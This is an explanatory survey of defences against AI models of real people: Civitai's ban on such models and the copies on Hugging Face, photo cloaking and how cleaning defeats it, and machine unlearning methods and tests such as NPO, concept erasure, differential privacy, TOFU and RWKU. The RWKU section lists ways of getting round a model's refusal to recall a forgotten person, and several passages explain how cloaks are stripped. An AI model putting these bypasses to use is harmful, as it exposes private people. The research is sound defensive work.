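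Download counts and tags also give little information about what people do with the models. One download may lead to no pictures or to thousands. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately generated no pictures, so they could not measure how many models produced sexual or realistic results.

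### Civitai's ban and the copies

Until 2025, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but allowed models that could generate them. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising the model with non-sexual pictures.

The change came after pressure from card payment processors. Civitai first stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025, it banned such content completely. The announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), applied the ban to any depiction of a real person, famous or private, sexual or not, and described it as a requirement for continuing talks with payment partners.

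Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers had counted roughly 34,000 a few months earlier, and the difference is probably due in large part to continued uploads. But Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and its users had already begun organizing to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media compared a list of deleted models supplied by Wagner and Cetinic with files on Hugging Face and found more than 5,000 of them there. Others may be on people's own computers or in private groups, where no platform can delete them.

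The copies on Hugging Face had bland names that didn't identify the people they depicted, and a separate website listed who each model depicted. If someone hid a model of Mira this way, neither a search of Hugging Face for her name nor a study that relies on names and tags would find it. Hugging Face could still detect exact copies by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of deleted files, but a newly trained model of the same person would have a different fingerprint.

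Accounts of Hugging Face's rules differ. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of these models. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people, only a ban on sexual content created without consent or used for harassment. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and encouraged people to report examples, though this does little for a woman who cannot find the model of her.

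Hosting sites are still a sensible place to act because there are few of them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that tens of model developers and tens of hosting sites supply thousands of people who modify open video models, and that these people in turn supply millions of users. A ban by one large host makes ready-made models harder to find, but it does not stop someone with 20 photographs from making a new one.

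Ghosh and colleagues write that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on Civitai in early 2026, despite the ban. Their data end four months before the ban, so they could not measure how much it had reduced them.

Attention has since moved to hosted image editors, which don't need to be trained on the victim's photographs. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review and approval an image-editing app had to go through before the public could use it.

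## Altering photographs so that models cannot learn from them

People cannot stop a stranger from downloading an open image model, but they may be able to make their photographs less useful for training it. Cloaking means making small changes to a photograph before it goes online, so that it looks the same to people but a model trained on it learns the face badly.

### How a program finds the changes

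Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, designed a cloak against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of one subject. Their program treats a photograph as a grid of colour values between 0 and 1, and it may change each value by at most a set bound, η. The default bound is 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary picture file. The ideal changes would solve this problem:

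choose δ₁, δ₂, … to maximize Σ L(θ*, xᵢ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ η,

where θ* = the weights θ that minimize Σ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an original photograph and δᵢ is the change to it. L_DB is DreamBooth's two-part loss, and L is its first part, the reconstruction loss. The second line describes the attacker, who fine-tunes a model on the altered photographs to get the weights θ*. The goal, in the first line, is to choose changes that make L as large as possible on the originals with those weights.

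This takes a lot of computation because one optimization sits inside another. Each change to the photographs also changes the attacker's final weights, so the program would have to repeat the whole fine-tuning to see the effect. One fine-tuning run took Le and colleagues 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so 50 rounds of changes would take more than 12 hours. To work out whether to raise or lower each colour value, the program would also have to trace that value's effect through all 1,000 training steps.

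Le and colleagues therefore use approximations. Their simpler method fine-tunes one stand-in model on untreated photographs, then alters the photographs to raise that model's penalty. But an attacker would train on the altered photographs, so the stand-in approximates the attacker's model poorly. Their better method updates the stand-in in rounds. Each round briefly fine-tunes a copy of the stand-in on untreated photographs, changes the photographs to raise the copy's penalty, and then fine-tunes the stand-in on the changed photographs. Fifty rounds take about five minutes.

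The test covered 50 people from each of two collections, with four photographs per person. A face-recognition program scored how closely the generated faces matched the real person, from about 0 for a stranger to 1 for a perfect match. In one collection, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.33, and the share of pictures with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. In the other, the score fell only from 0.68 to 0.50.

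A face-match score of about 0.4 is not low enough to protect the person pictured. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated pictures with an average score of 0.43, and seven face-recognition systems accepted most of them as the right person when set to accept a stranger about once in 10,000 comparisons.

A looser bound protects the photograph better but makes the alteration more visible. The table gives the results for the first collection. The middle column shows how close the altered photograph is to the original in decibels, where a value ten decibels lower means the average squared difference is ten times as large.

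| Largest change per colour value | Closeness to the original | Identity match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 48.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 38.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 34.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 28.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 26.0 | 0.15 |

### Less visible and faster cloaks

Later designers looked for weaker points in the model. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) targets the middle layers of the noise-removing network, which hold high-level features such as facial appearance. A lighter variant that adjusts only the small part of those layers connecting the picture to the caption came first in 10 of the paper's 12 comparisons. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes programs trained on human preferences and uses them in reverse, pushing the attacker's model towards pictures that people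 would find ugly, both overall and in the face.

Most cloaks change nearly every pixel, which can leave faint stripes on the skin. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAL, a cloak that changes only 5% of pixels. Stable Diffusion first compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, each with an average and a variance. SEAL searches for the pixels and colour changes that raise the variance most, which makes the compressed picture unreliable, and it avoids crowding the changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. The identity match was 0.68 when the 5% of pixels were chosen at random and 0.07 with the best 5%.

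The table shows Yang and colleagues' comparison on one collection. VCPro is a recent method designed to be hard to see.

| Method | Closeness to the original | Identity match | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | – | 0.71 | 0% |
| Mist | 28.6 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 34.3 | 0.35 | 40% |
| VCPro | 37.4 | 0.59 | 1% |
| SEAL | 41.0 | 0.08 | 93% |

Cloaking has also become faster. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained a small diffusion model to produce cloaks without a new search for each photograph. It takes about one second per picture, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth and nearly 28 minutes for MetaCloak, a method designed to withstand processing. To score protection, they multiplied the identity match by the share of pictures with a detectable face. The score was 0.443 without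 a cloak, 0.151 with the best of nine older methods, 0.061 with their cloak and 0.084 with a fainter version of it.

### Tools that need only one photograph

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL does not affect encoder-based tools, which need one photograph and no fine-tuning.

*No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents IDGuardian, which is meant to work against tools that need no fine-tuning as well as against fine-tuning. It alters the photograph so that two encoders extract a different face from it and the generator's noise removal drifts away from the real face. The table shows the identity match for five systems, of which IP-Adapter, Infinite-ID and PhotoMaker need no fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues average the scores from three face-recognition programs, so their results are not directly comparable with those above.

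| System | No cloak | Anti-DreamBooth | IDGuardian | IDGuardian after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter (SDXL version) | 0.582 | 0.548 | 0.126 | 0.340 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.444 | 0.384 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.272 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.433 | 0.336 | 0.331 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.594 | 0.301 | 0.322 |

Anti-DreamBooth barely helps against the tools that need no fine-tuning. IDGuardian helps a great deal in some cases, but Infinite-ID still produced a fairly close likeness. The best result in the table is against the system Xiong and colleagues used to compute the cloak, and compression weakened that result the most.

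### What has to be true for cloaking to work

The case for cloaking rests on four premises:

- Every public photograph of the person carries a cloak.
- The cloak works on whatever model the attacker uses, including models that nobody has built yet.
- It survives compression and deliberate cleaning.
- Nobody holds an untreated picture.

If all four hold, a stranger cannot teach a model that person's face.

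People rarely control every public photograph of themselves, since employers, clubs and friends post them too. Le and colleagues tested mixtures of four photographs. The match was 0.33 when all four were cloaked, 0.43 with one untreated photograph, 0.53 with two and 0.61 with three, against 0.63 with no cloak. They describe the result with two cloaked photographs as still effective, although it is closer to no protection than to full protection. SEAL did better. With half the photographs treated, 69% of the generated pictures had no detectable face. But an attacker who has enough untreated photographs can leave out the others. Le and colleagues say the problem would go away if all social media applied cloaks, with lawmakers' support. A one-second cloak makes that more practical than it was in 2023, but only new uploads would be covered.

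Cloaks carry over well between similar models. Anti-DreamBooth still worked when the attacker used another version of Stable Diffusion or a different rare word in the caption. SDXL is harder to protect against because it replaces several of the parts that a cloak targets. When Park and colleagues made cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned SDXL on the cloaked photographs, five older methods gave no protection, while their own method reduced the score from 0.662 to 0.461. They suggest training the cloak-maker against several models at once, but say it is an open question whether this would carry over to newer ones. The best evidence that it might comes from Xiong and colleagues, who found that IDGuardian also lowered the match on InfiniteYou, which uses a different type of generator, and on commercial services such as Seedream 4.0. Even so, a photograph already online keeps its original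 cloak, so an attacker can wait for a new model that may defeat it.

### Compression and cleaning

Websites routinely compress and resize uploaded pictures, and compression discards the kind of small changes that people don't notice. Le and colleagues found that compression alone raised the match for Anti-DreamBooth from 0.33 to between 0.49 and 0.59. They still called the cloak reasonably robust, because the generated pictures had visible flaws. For SEAL, compression raised the match from 0.09 to 0.66, almost the same as with no cloak.

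In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight cloaks against photo editors and programs that make a portrait talk. One of them, DF-RAP, was designed with social networks' compression in mind. When Sun and colleagues compressed and then shrank the treated photographs, the similarity between edits of the DF-RAP photographs and edits of the untreated originals rose from 0.51 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. FaceLock lost less protection, with similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.60. They warn that even taking a screenshot may accidentally weaken a cloak.

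Park and colleagues address this by including such processing in the training. Their score rose only from 0.070 to 0.123 after compression, compared with 0.420 for unprotected photographs. This is good evidence that a cloak can survive ordinary sharing, at least when the attacker uses the model it was made for.

Deliberate cleaning is a harder problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, treated photographs with four cloaks, cleaned them in three ways and fine-tuned a model on the results. They gave the cloaks an advantage by tailoring them to the exact model and caption that the attacker would use. The table shows the identity match for one person, which was 0.69 without a cloak.

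| Cloak | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55–0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.66–0.71 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.67–0.70 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.63–0.65 |

Cleaning removed most or all of the protection from the first three methods. HF-ADB's changes were harder to remove, but they had barely protected the person even before cleaning. The simplest cleaning method used no machine learning. An attacker would also have reason to try cleaning the photographs, since the cloak may leave visible patterns and the first fine-tuning would go badly.

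One person is a small sample, but Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second person, and Park and colleagues saw it in a test on ten people. In that test, after the strongest cleaning, every cloak scored about the same as no cloak, including Park and colleagues' own (0.411 against 0.408). Xiong and colleagues report that IDGuardian withstood one method designed to remove cloaks, which suggests that the outcome depends on the cleaning. But an attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Park and colleagues propose including stronger cleaning in the training, but don't yet know whether that would help.

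### Mira's 20 photographs

The designers of cloaking tools assume that the attacker starts from published photographs. In Le and colleagues' method, the user posts the altered picture and keeps the original private. Cloaking does not protect against a former partner, a colleague or anyone who has photographed the user at a party, because they already have an unaltered picture.

Her 20 public photographs are also untreated, so if she cloaks only new ones, an attacker can use the old ones. Park and colleagues' method would process all 20 in well under a minute, and she could then replace the ones on her own pages. But copies would remain wherever other people had posted or saved them, and an attacker needs only a few.

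A cloak might still stop a careless attacker who uploads Mira's current profile picture to a tool without first removing the cloak. Someone with no public photographs yet would benefit more. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both warn of a false sense of security, which could harm Mira if it led her to post photographs she would otherwise have kept private.

### Building the safeguard into the service

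Dai and colleagues consider a different case, in which people willingly give a service their selfies and then share the portraits it makes. Strangers could use face recognition to identify them from those portraits. Their method, IDDM, has the service alternate between fine-tuning on the private photographs and slightly altering some of them, so that the model's portraits look less like the person to face-recognition programs.

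With a plain caption, the identity match fell from 0.69 to 0.43, and the share of portraits that face recognition accepted as the right person fell from 94% to 62%. With a caption asking for a studio-style portrait, that share fell from 69% to 23%. The portraits remained usable, and customers could choose a closer likeness with less privacy. Only the service ever has the altered photographs, so cleaning pictures found online does not undo the protection.

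IDDM depends on the service choosing to use it and on the customer having the right to upload the photographs. It does not stop a stranger from fine-tuning an open model on Mira's pictures at home.

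## What it means for a model to forget a person

Cloaking a photograph or taking down a newsletter helps only against models that have not yet trained on it. If Mira's number is already in a model's weights, she would have to ask the developer to make the model forget it, and developers can mean different things by "forget".

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which undoes the effect of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which keeps information out of a model's answers. Suppression can leave the weights untouched, so the information may come out another way. Even if removal succeeds completely, the model can still give the same answer.

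### Comparison with a model that never had the data

Deleting a row from a database is simple because the row is in one place, but a training example slightly changes a great many of a model's weights. Researchers therefore define removal by comparison with a model that never trained on the data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the definition. The developer has a training set and picks out a forget set, the part that must go. The rest is the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Removal is exact if the procedure produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as training from scratch on the retain set would. Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference:

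Dist(models after unlearning, models trained only on the retain set) ≤ τ

Dist is the developer's chosen measure of difference, applied to either the weights or the answers, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet one of these definitions.

Neither definition requires ignorance. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that only the knowledge a model owes to the forget set has to go. They use an existing score for how much a model owes to one example:

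probability of the right answer after training with the example − probability after training without it

Suppose a model gives Mira's number with probability 0.001, and a model trained without the newsletter gives it with probability 0.00000001. Forgetting her requires removing nearly all of the 0.001. Now suppose the first model calls her a physiotherapist 6% of the time, and the second does so 5% of the time because it is a plausible job for her. Forgetting her requires removing only one percentage point, so a model that had forgotten her perfectly would still sometimes get her job right.

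### Answers that survive removal

Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without any data about a particular person. If a user gives it the person's address and a few other public details, the model can infer something about the person's health from its training data about similar people, and the inference may be correct. A retrained model could even produce a phone number from its forget set, because it has still learned the general pattern of phone numbers, though it would be extremely unlikely to produce any particular number.

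CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because its training set included people's own photographs of the character. A developer who removed every portrait of a film star could have the same problem if crowd shots and fan photographs of the star remained in the training data.

A retrained model can also get the facts back from its input, for instance by finding the newsletter in a web search.

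Removal does not help when a model invents a criminal conviction, because the forget set (the training data to be removed) would be empty. Developers would have to suppress the claim or edit the model, which means training it to give a different answer about the person.

### Retraining in parts

The obvious way to achieve exact removal is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this is too expensive for any developer to do for each request, but a developer could collect many requests and handle them in one run.

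Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, discusses SISA, an older method for reducing the work of retraining, and tests a newer method. In SISA, the developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. If the data is in 20 parts and Mira's newsletter is in one of them, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the work further, because retraining can start from the last copy made before the newsletter was used.

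The saving shrinks quickly as copies and requests increase. Three copies of the newsletter would probably fall in three different parts. With 100 requests for one page each, placed at random, on average only about one part in 170 would be unaffected, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. Each model also trains on only a twentieth of the data, which would make it much weaker than one large model. The service also has to run all 20.

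Abdullah X's method keeps a single model and replays its training. The original run records the order of the examples, the random choices and the size of each adjustment, and saves copies of the model at intervals. To remove some examples, the method goes back to the last copy saved before the first of them appeared, then repeats the rest of the run with a blank dummy in place of each one. On a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, replaying without a random 5% of the records gave weights bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate reference run that also left them out.

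It saved almost no time. The replay took about 52 minutes, against 53 for the original run, because one of the deleted records had come up near the start. If m deleted records are scattered at random through a run, the expected share to replay is about

m / (m + 1),

which is 50% for one record, 75% for the three copies of Mira's newsletter and 95% for 20 records.

The method also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't remove the newsletter from a commercial model whose developer didn't keep the record the method needs. SISA has the same limitation. The test covered only extra training that Abdullah X gave to a finished model on a single graphics processor. The record lists which examples the training run used, so if their labels identify people, keeping it may conflict with the deletion.

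### Training in reverse

Most proposed methods adjust the finished model. Training lowers the model's loss on a text, so the simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the texts to be forgotten (the forget set) in the hope of cancelling the original training.

The penalty has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard to make Mira's number less likely even after the model has practically stopped producing it. This changes weights that the model needs for everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth adjustment, then rapidly got worse and eventually wrote gibberish.

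Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimizes

(2/β) × ln(1 + rᵝ), averaged over the forget set,

where r is the probability the model now gives to a text divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. The number β controls how soon the push weakens, and as β approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so with β = 1 the loss is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. When the text has become ten times less likely, r is 0.1 and the loss is 2 × ln 1.1, or 0.19. Only 0.19 is left to gain, however much further the probability falls.

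The table compares the two methods. It shows the gradient ascent loss relative to its starting value. The push is how strongly each method drives the probability further down, relative to gradient ascent, which is set to 1.

| r | Gradient ascent loss | Push | NPO loss (β = 1) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

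Under gradient ascent, the loss on the text to be forgotten rises by another 2.30 each time the text's probability falls tenfold, with no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple model that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO).

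Either method works better with a second term that penalizes the model for getting worse on a retain set, much as DreamBooth's second term keeps the model from drawing every dog as the target dog. Zhang and colleagues expected the second term to preserve the model's general abilities, and were surprised that it also improved the forgetting. They suspect it keeps sentences well formed while the first term changes the facts in them.

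The weakening push protects the model but may not protect Mira. Suppose that, given the text before her number, a model completes it with probability 0.3. Once this falls to 0.003, the push has only 2% of its original strength. If the developer stopped there, an attacker with the same text would have an even chance of getting the number in about 230 tries, compared with tens of millions for a retrained model. NPO measures progress against the model's own starting point because the developer has no retrained model to compare with.

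A developer could also make the opposite error by pushing the probability of "physiotherapist" down to zero. The model would then differ from a retrained one, which would sometimes produce that word by chance.

Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention, so they put gradient ascent and NPO under removal, though they add that a growing body of work suggests such methods function more like suppression. Yoon and colleagues put both under suppression because neither is guaranteed to produce a model that matches a retrained one. The second classification is more useful for Mira because she cares whether the number can still be recovered, whatever the developer intended.

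### Scrambling the model's internal signals

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Some methods interfere with these lists instead of the output probabilities. In representation misdirection, the developer fine-tunes the model so that, on text like the forget set, the numbers in a middle layer move towards a fixed random pattern. A second term in the training loss keeps the numbers close to their original values on other text. When the forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive noise and the answer becomes incoherent.

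A model that had never trained on a page about Mira would make up something fluent about her, as models do for invented names. Yoon and colleagues therefore class methods that make a model incoherent about her as obfuscation. For a private person, the incoherence may itself reveal that somebody asked for the name to be removed, since the model writes sensibly about other unknown names.

### Erasing a face

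Concept erasure applies similar ideas to image generators. The difference between Stable Diffusion's noise estimates with and without a caption steers the picture towards what the caption describes, and one common kind of erasure uses that difference in reverse. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model for reference and fine-tunes another copy so that, when the caption is the person's name, its estimate approaches

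estimate without caption − η × (estimate with the name − estimate without caption),

where η sets the strength. If one value in the estimate is 0.20 without a caption and 0.50 with the name, the name contributes +0.30. With η = 1 the new target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the name now steers the picture away from the face by as much as it used to steer towards it. Another kind trains the model to treat the name like a general phrase such as "a woman".

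The method needs no training photographs because the reference copy supplies everything required. This helps when nobody can find all the pictures of a film star, but it also means that the method targets the link between certain words and a face. Other wording may still produce the face, and the model may become worse at depicting people with similar names.

Making a model forget Mira would help her very little, since a model trained on 20 pictures of her probably never linked her name to her face. It also wouldn't stop a stranger from fine-tuning the model on her photographs or uploading one to an image editor. If the model is open, people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it.

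### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They then found a few other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment accusation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again.

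The behaviour fits an output filter, a program that checks the model's output and stops the reply if it contains a listed string. The filter needs no training and works immediately. It can also stop an invented accusation, which removal cannot do.

A name filter matches a string of letters, which many people may share. The filter on "David Mayer" affected a theatre historian, a member of the Rothschild banking family and any other David Mayer who wanted help with a CV. It blocked true and useful sentences along with false ones. Someone could also have put the name in a document to make ChatGPT stop partway through summarizing it.

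The filter did not change the weights. It also did not apply to OpenAI's API, where developers could use the names without trouble. Even on the website, a filter that looks only for a name would let through a description of the person or a phone number without the name.

Mira's name is rare, so a filter on it would inconvenience hardly anyone else. But OpenAI would have to keep her name on a list for as long as the filter ran, along with her number if the filter covered that too. Bogen and colleagues note this tension between suppressing information and deleting it.

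### A limit set before training

Differential privacy avoids the need to find and undo a person's influence by limiting it from the start. At each training step, a program works out the change to the weights that each text sequence calls for, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee is that, for any possible result,

P(result after training with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(result after training without it) + δ,

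and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee also covers anything computed from the result later. An attacker can therefore ask any question, or inspect the weights, without getting around it.

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model released in September 2025, has ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). Since e² is about 7.4, training on one sequence can make any given output at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model that had never trained on Mira's number would give it in one in 100 million replies, VaultGemma would give it in at most about one in 13.5 million.

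This limit applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but her number may appear in several. Removing them one at a time can change the probability by up to another factor of 7.4 each time, so the limit for k sequences is a factor of e^(2k), and δ grows as well.

| Sequences containing her number | Largest factor | Highest chance allowed per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 13.5 million |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 250,000 |
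| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 10 | 485 million | No limit |
| 40 | More than 10³⁴ | No limit |

For someone who appears in 40 sequences, the formula's upper limit on the chance that the model recites the number is 100%. The formula gives only upper limits, and the real chances may be far lower. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that converting a guarantee for one record into one for a group this way generally gives loose limits. Calculating the group's limit directly would give a tighter one for a handful of sequences, but it would still weaken with each sequence added.

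Three web pages can also become more than three sequences, because Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. The guarantee counts each repeat separately. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a post announcing the model, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally provide one that occurs in many. The guarantee therefore protects Mira better than the politician, whose biography appears on many pages.

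They also say that protecting each user would be better where the developer knows whose data is whose. Nobody knows that for a web crawl. Mira's clinic knows which patient wrote each message, so when it fine-tunes a chatbot it could set the limit per patient, however many messages each one wrote.

There is good evidence that VaultGemma memorized little of its training data. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never produced the next 50, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison showed some memorization. But VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google says it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

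It was the largest open model trained entirely this way when it came out, and no larger one seems to have followed, though it is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, an audit from November 2026, still uses it as its privately pretrained model.

Some researchers argue that a model trained with differential privacy needs no unlearning, because it is already nearly the same as one that never had the person's data. The mathematics partly supports this, since one common definition of approximate unlearning uses the same inequality as differential privacy. A developer whose training satisfied it could therefore respond to a request to forget one sequence by doing nothing. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that limiting the influence of data in advance does not fulfil a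 later request to remove it. The argument fails in any case for a person whose data is spread over many sequences.

### Who draws up Mira's forget set

Every definition of removal takes the forget set as given. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but Mira cannot list the data to be erased because she does not know what the developer scraped. She may know only about the club's newsletter page. The developer has the data but has not sorted it by person. Searching for her name and number would miss a page that calls her "Mira from the clinic" and might return pages about another Mira Tolvane. To find her data more accurately, the developer would need more information about her than it had before.

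Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the effect of the listed examples from removing everything the model learned about a subject. If the developer removes one newsletter page but misses the other two, those pages stay in the retain set, and a model retrained perfectly on that set may still output her number. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can leave out records that contributed to the answer.

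Photographs are harder to handle. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the set should include only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Finding them would mean searching the whole collection with error-prone software, and in practice running face recognition on everyone else in it. Removing a team photograph because of Mira also removes her colleagues, who may want to stay.

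Even a complete list would not show what Mira wants the model to forget. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could cover his life, his books, quotations or other people's discussion of the books. Mira presumably wants her mobile number removed, but perhaps not the clinic page that brings her patients. Somebody has to decide what the request covers. Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who makes the request, the party that authorizes it and the operator that carries it out. The developer of a commercial chatbot will often both authorize the request and carry it out.

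A system that deletes data on request also has to check who is asking. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that, for some kinds of computation, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole data set by requesting deletions. The attack works if the system always behaves exactly as though it had been retrained without the deleted records, even though the same computations would be safe if nobody could delete anything. The result does not concern language models directly, but it shows that exact removal for one person can expose the data of those who remain.

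## Tests of whether a person has been forgotten

Outsiders cannot check whether a commercial chatbot has forgotten a particular person, because nobody has a copy trained without the pages about that person to compare it with. Researchers have instead built smaller tests, in which they either control a model's training data or question the model before and after unlearning.

### Invented authors

The most widely used test is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned two small models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

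These invented authors appear in no model's pretraining data, so the researchers know exactly where each fact came from. The comparison model also takes little compute to make, since the researchers only have to fine-tune the same starting model on the remaining authors. The set-up imitates the case of a private person named in a single Wikipedia article. When GPT-4 chose the details itself, it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and kept using words such as "echoes" and "shadows" in their book titles, so the researchers supplied birthplaces, genres and title words to make the authors more varied.

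Maini and colleagues score each question with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

One test of whether a model has forgotten an author divides the average probability it gives to wrong answers about the author by the probability it gives to the right answer. The test adjusts each probability for the length of the answer and rewords the right answer, because the model may only have learned to repeat one sentence. If a model gives the reworded answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.10 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model that never trained on the author should give right and wrong answers about the same probability, so its ratio should be near 1.

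A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the comparison model. It gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value is the desired result here, because it means the test found no clear difference between the models.

All four methods tested did badly. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. When there were more authors to forget, some models scored well on forgetting but had become useless, and a few wrote gibberish. In one run, the damage was worst for the other invented authors, milder for real authors and almost absent for general knowledge.

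Newer methods did better within months of TOFU's release. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 for forgetting two authors. But the test for two authors uses only 40 questions, which is too few to detect any but large differences. A high p-value is therefore weaker evidence that forgetting succeeded than a low one is that it failed.

TOFU is also more artificial than Mira's case. Its models learned about the authors at the end of training, from five passes over tidy question-and-answer pairs, whereas her newsletter was one page among billions. The unlearning method receives the exact list of facts to forget, which Mira's developer does not have. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU leaves out the separate problem of finding this list.

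### Famous people and no forget set

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting on 200 famous people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, whom models already know from pretraining. It supplies only the person to forget, and the model itself writes a text about that person to serve as the forget set. Gradient ascent removed about as much knowledge of the person with the model's own text as with Wikipedia's, and did less damage to what the model knew about related subjects.

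Jin and colleagues test whether a model has forgotten a person with three kinds of question. Some ask it to fill a gap in a Wikipedia sentence, some ask for the same kind of fact directly, and some use one of nine ways of getting round a refusal, such as asking in another language or describing the person and asking for the name. The test also covers neighbouring facts, which the model should retain. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played its main character in the film.

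The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed one at a time. The score is roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply.

| Method | Fill the gap | Direct question | Attack question | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Telling the model to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
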